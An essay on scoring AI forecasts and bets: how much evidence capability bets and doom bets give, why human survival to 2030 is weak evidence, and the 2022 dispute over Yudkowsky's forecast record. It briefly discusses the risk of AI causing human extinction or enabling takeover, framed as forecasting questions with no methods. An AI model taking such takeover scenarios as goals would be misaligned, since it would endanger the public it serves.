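Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on a second bet. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered 15 more, including that the world would get warmer and that there would be less cropland per person. Simon refused because he cared about human welfare, and thought these bets were like betting on the condition of a running track instead of the athletes' performance. Caplan's *Truth Serum* discusses a later study of these bets, in which extending the deadline changes the winner.

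### Fast progress and danger

Most AI bets, including the olympiad, Caplan's exams, the ten tasks and the growth bets, test how much AI can do or how much it changes the economy. If AI does well, capability sceptics have lost an argument, but the question the two sides care about most, whether people can control AI, remains open.

Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both give transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. The pessimist thinks it would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the optimist thinks 0.5%. They therefore put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that arrives by 2040 at 5% and 0.125%. If an impressive result then persuades both to raise the 25% to 40%, as Christiano said a gold medal might do for him, their estimates rise to 8% and 0.2%, and the pessimist's is still 40 times the optimist's.

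Fast progress leaves less time for safety research, so the pessimist might raise the 20% figure too. The optimist might answer that the new systems are useful because they mostly do what people ask. They would need evidence about how AI systems behave to settle this, and a medal or a growth statistic provides almost none.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make suitably limited use of the olympiad result. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for If Anyone Builds It, their book on the danger of superintelligence, cites the 2.3% chance superforecasters gave AI of winning a gold medal by 2025 as a sign that AI keeps arriving sooner than experts expect. That is a fair argument for acting early if one already thinks superintelligence would be deadly, but it gives an optimist no reason to start thinking so.

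Barnett's Manifold question, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, comes closer to testing the danger itself. It describes a scenario in which AI systems earn a larger share of world output than human workers do, and some people are still alive 24 months later. If a pessimist gave survival under those conditions 5% and an optimist gave it 99%, survival would provide log₂(0.99 ÷ 0.05), or 4.3 bits, of evidence for the optimist's view. No bet on benchmarks or exams provides nearly as much. But traders are forecasting whether Yudkowsky would then admit he was wrong, which they put at 46%, and he could reply that the AI was not yet smart enough to be the kind he meant. The evidence would also arrive only after society had taken the risk.

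### What survival until 2030 would be worth

The doom bets do concern danger, and the optimists will win them if people are still alive on the agreed dates. How much credit they deserve depends on what the pessimists expected. Suppose an optimist gave a 99.9% chance of surviving until 2030. If the pessimist gave 50%, survival earns the optimist

log₂(0.999 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 1 bit.

If the pessimist gave the actual outcome a 90% chance and the optimist gave it 99.9%, the outcome provides log₂(0.999 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.15 bits, of evidence for the optimist. An observer who had thought them equally likely to be right would then favor the optimist by only 53% to 47%.

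| Pessimist's chance of doom by 2030 | Credit to the optimist if people survive | Credit to the pessimist if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 50% | 1.0 bit | 9.0 bits |
| 90% | 3.3 bits | 9.8 bits |
| 99% | 6.6 bits | 10.0 bits |

Survival to 2030 would be strong evidence against a forecast of near-certain doom by that date and weak evidence against a forecast of 10%. Counting each year separately adds nothing, because the evidence from the individual years sums to the same total. Survival to 2026 is no evidence against a pessimist who expects all the danger in 2028 and 2029.

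How much survival counts as evidence also depends on whether superintelligence arrived. Suppose two people both give it a 40% chance of arriving by 2030, but one thinks it would kill everyone with probability 95% and the other with probability 1%. The first then gives humanity a 62% chance of surviving and the second 99.6%, so survival alone provides about 0.7 bits of evidence for the second person's view. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2030, survival provides no evidence, since both gave that outcome a 60% chance. If it has arrived, survival provides 4.3 bits. Someone who checks in January 2030 should therefore ask what has been built as well as whether people are alive.

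Survival seems to give the optimist some credit, though some people doubt that it can count as evidence, because nobody could ever observe the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie answered a similar doubt with the example of a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man could not have noticed being dead, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Philosophers still argue about such cases.

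Yudkowsky is hard to score because his main claim has no date. He says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. *If Anyone Builds It* calls the arrival date a "hard call" that he and Soares do not claim they can make. It points out that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but could not have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

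He has still given some hints. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) quotes him acknowledging that his behavior seemed to reveal a median date for AGI "well before 2050". In a February 2024 *Guardian* interview, excerpted by beSpacific, he said that if forced to give probabilities, he felt humanity's remaining time was "more like five years than 50 years", and that it could be two years or ten.

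If this remark meant a constant yearly risk with an even chance of doom within five years, it implied about a 44% chance of surviving until January 2030, and survival would leave his forecast scoring 1.2 bits worse than Caplan's. If it meant an even chance within ten years, the gap would be 0.6 bits. These are loose readings of an offhand remark, and his 2017 bet doesn't establish his odds either, since he warned that it did not necessarily represent a strong view. Survival until 2030 should therefore count modestly against his view of the timing. It should hardly count against his claim about what superintelligence would do, unless superintelligence has arrived by then.

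A forecaster can also revise a date before it passes. One ending of the "AI 2027" scenario has AI killing everyone by mid-2030. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the forecasters later moved superintelligence to 2034 and gave no new date for the destruction of humanity. They were right to change their forecast when AI progress seemed slower than in the scenario. But a reader keeping score should grade the old forecast as well as the new one, which can't be graded on when humanity is destroyed.

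### Who can collect

The right-hand column of the table above is useless to a pessimist, because if doom comes, nobody will be left to credit them with the 6.6 to 10 bits they have earned. Prepayment gives them some money beforehand, but not a reputation for having been right. A commenter called lc wrote under Jotto999's post that a safety researcher who makes a prominent forecast of AGI is in a "lose-lose situation", because everyone dies if the forecast is right, and if it is wrong, critics use it to dismiss the researcher as a crank and people stop listening shortly before the real danger arrives.

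Another commenter, swarriner, objected that Yudkowsky is already famous for predicting doom, so staying vague about dates does little to protect him from ridicule and mainly makes him harder to rebut. Pessimists do seem to have a real reason to avoid giving dates, but it also seems reasonable for an audience to distrust them for it.

The asymmetry distorts any public tally of wins. Any tally of bets on doom by 2030 that anyone could read in 2030 would show the optimists winning every bet, whether the chance of doom had been 90% or one in a million. Humanity's survival is evidence about the risk, but it is only one piece of evidence, however many people bet on it. If Caplan collects from both Yudkowsky and Colbourn in January 2030, his two wins will therefore count as a single piece of evidence about AI.

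Tallies also leave out the odds. In 2022 a commenter noted that an online register of bets showed two losses for Yudkowsky and no wins. In one of those bets he had risked 1 to win 20, so he needed less than a 5% chance of winning to break even on average, and he was very likely to lose. He has since won the olympiad bet, again on something he had thought unlikely.

For these reasons, pessimists could easily win the settled bets on AI progress while optimists win those on survival. Each camp could then cite only the bets it won. But the full set of results is what one would expect if AI had advanced quickly and its most dangerous forms had not yet arrived, and both camps can accept that explanation.

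### The quarrel over Yudkowsky's track record

Because few bets exist, people also argue about who has been right in general. In the spring of 2022, forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for a weak form of AGI several years closer, partly because DeepMind had released Gato, a single model that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm. Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters for moving their estimates in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that a better reasoner would have anticipated years before.

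Jotto999, who forecasts on Metaculus, replied that Yudkowsky had no published forecast to compare with Metaculus's. He likened Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble without saying when, then takes credit after every fall in the market. He argued that a real track record consists of forecasts recorded in advance, worded clearly enough that people agree on the outcome, and expressed as probabilities. There must also be enough of them to rule out luck and selective memory.

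Yudkowsky answered that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what Metaculus forecasters expected their own forecast to be in three years, which implied that it would move again, and within a month it did. Eli Tyre pointed out that if it had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would have forgotten it. Another commenter, artifex, thought the prediction was too easy. The Metaculus date moved so much that he gave an 80% chance of another five-year drop within the next three years. If Yudkowsky had been 95% sure, he would have scored log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.80), or a quarter of a bit. The date afterwards moved more than five years later, then earlier again by about as much.

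David Johnston, one of the forecasters Yudkowsky had mocked, also had a sensible reason for the jump. The Metaculus question required one system to do several unrelated things, and Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to build one. Gato showed that somebody would, so he moved his own date from 2034 to 2026. He had changed his mind about what laboratories would choose to work on, which does not mean he had overlooked how capable AI was.

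Others defended Yudkowsky on narrower grounds. Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that someone can reasonably think one Metaculus estimate is wrong without being a better forecaster in general, as a physicist might about a physics question. He also endorsed a friend's point that many of the most important questions don't suit precise forecasts, though the friend had added that precise forecasts are much harder to fake, which is Jotto999's main argument.

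Yudkowsky had also cited his 2008 debate with Hanson about whether AI would improve itself abruptly, saying that events had favored him. In his support, Zack M. Davis noted that Hanson had predicted AI would learn from Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing first. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky looked better overall, especially on how soon AI would matter. But he thought Yudkowsky looked worse on the central question of whether a small group could suddenly take over the world with AI, since leading projects now cost billions of dollars and depend heavily on scale. Each man had been right about something, and nobody had agreed beforehand how much each part should count.

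Christiano also explained why better records are rare. He expected the olympiad result to be "mostly noise" and thought that betting might leave both him and Yudkowsky worse off, because people find it easier to taunt someone over a mistake than to gloat about a win. That imbalance discourages the forecasts that Jotto999 wanted.

Jotto999's case is strong against anyone who claims to have outpredicted other people without showing the predictions. It helps less in deciding whom to believe about extinction. He argued that someone with good three-year forecasts should have a better chance of being right about the next thirty years. That is plausible, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament, short-term accuracy showed no clear relationship to estimates of long-term risk, so an audience might not be able to tell from even a long public record which side to trust about the danger.

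A month later, Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, collected examples from Yudkowsky's past instead of waiting for new forecasts. After reading old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, he thought Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. He explained how he had found the examples so that readers could judge how representative they were. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders complained that Jotto999 welcomed this informal evidence after rejecting the informal evidence in Yudkowsky's favor.

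In a later review of Jotto999's post, David Manheim agreed that people in the AI debate rarely base their confidence on scored forecasts. But he thought the post focused too much on Yudkowsky, since hardly anyone else in the debate had a significant forecasting record either.
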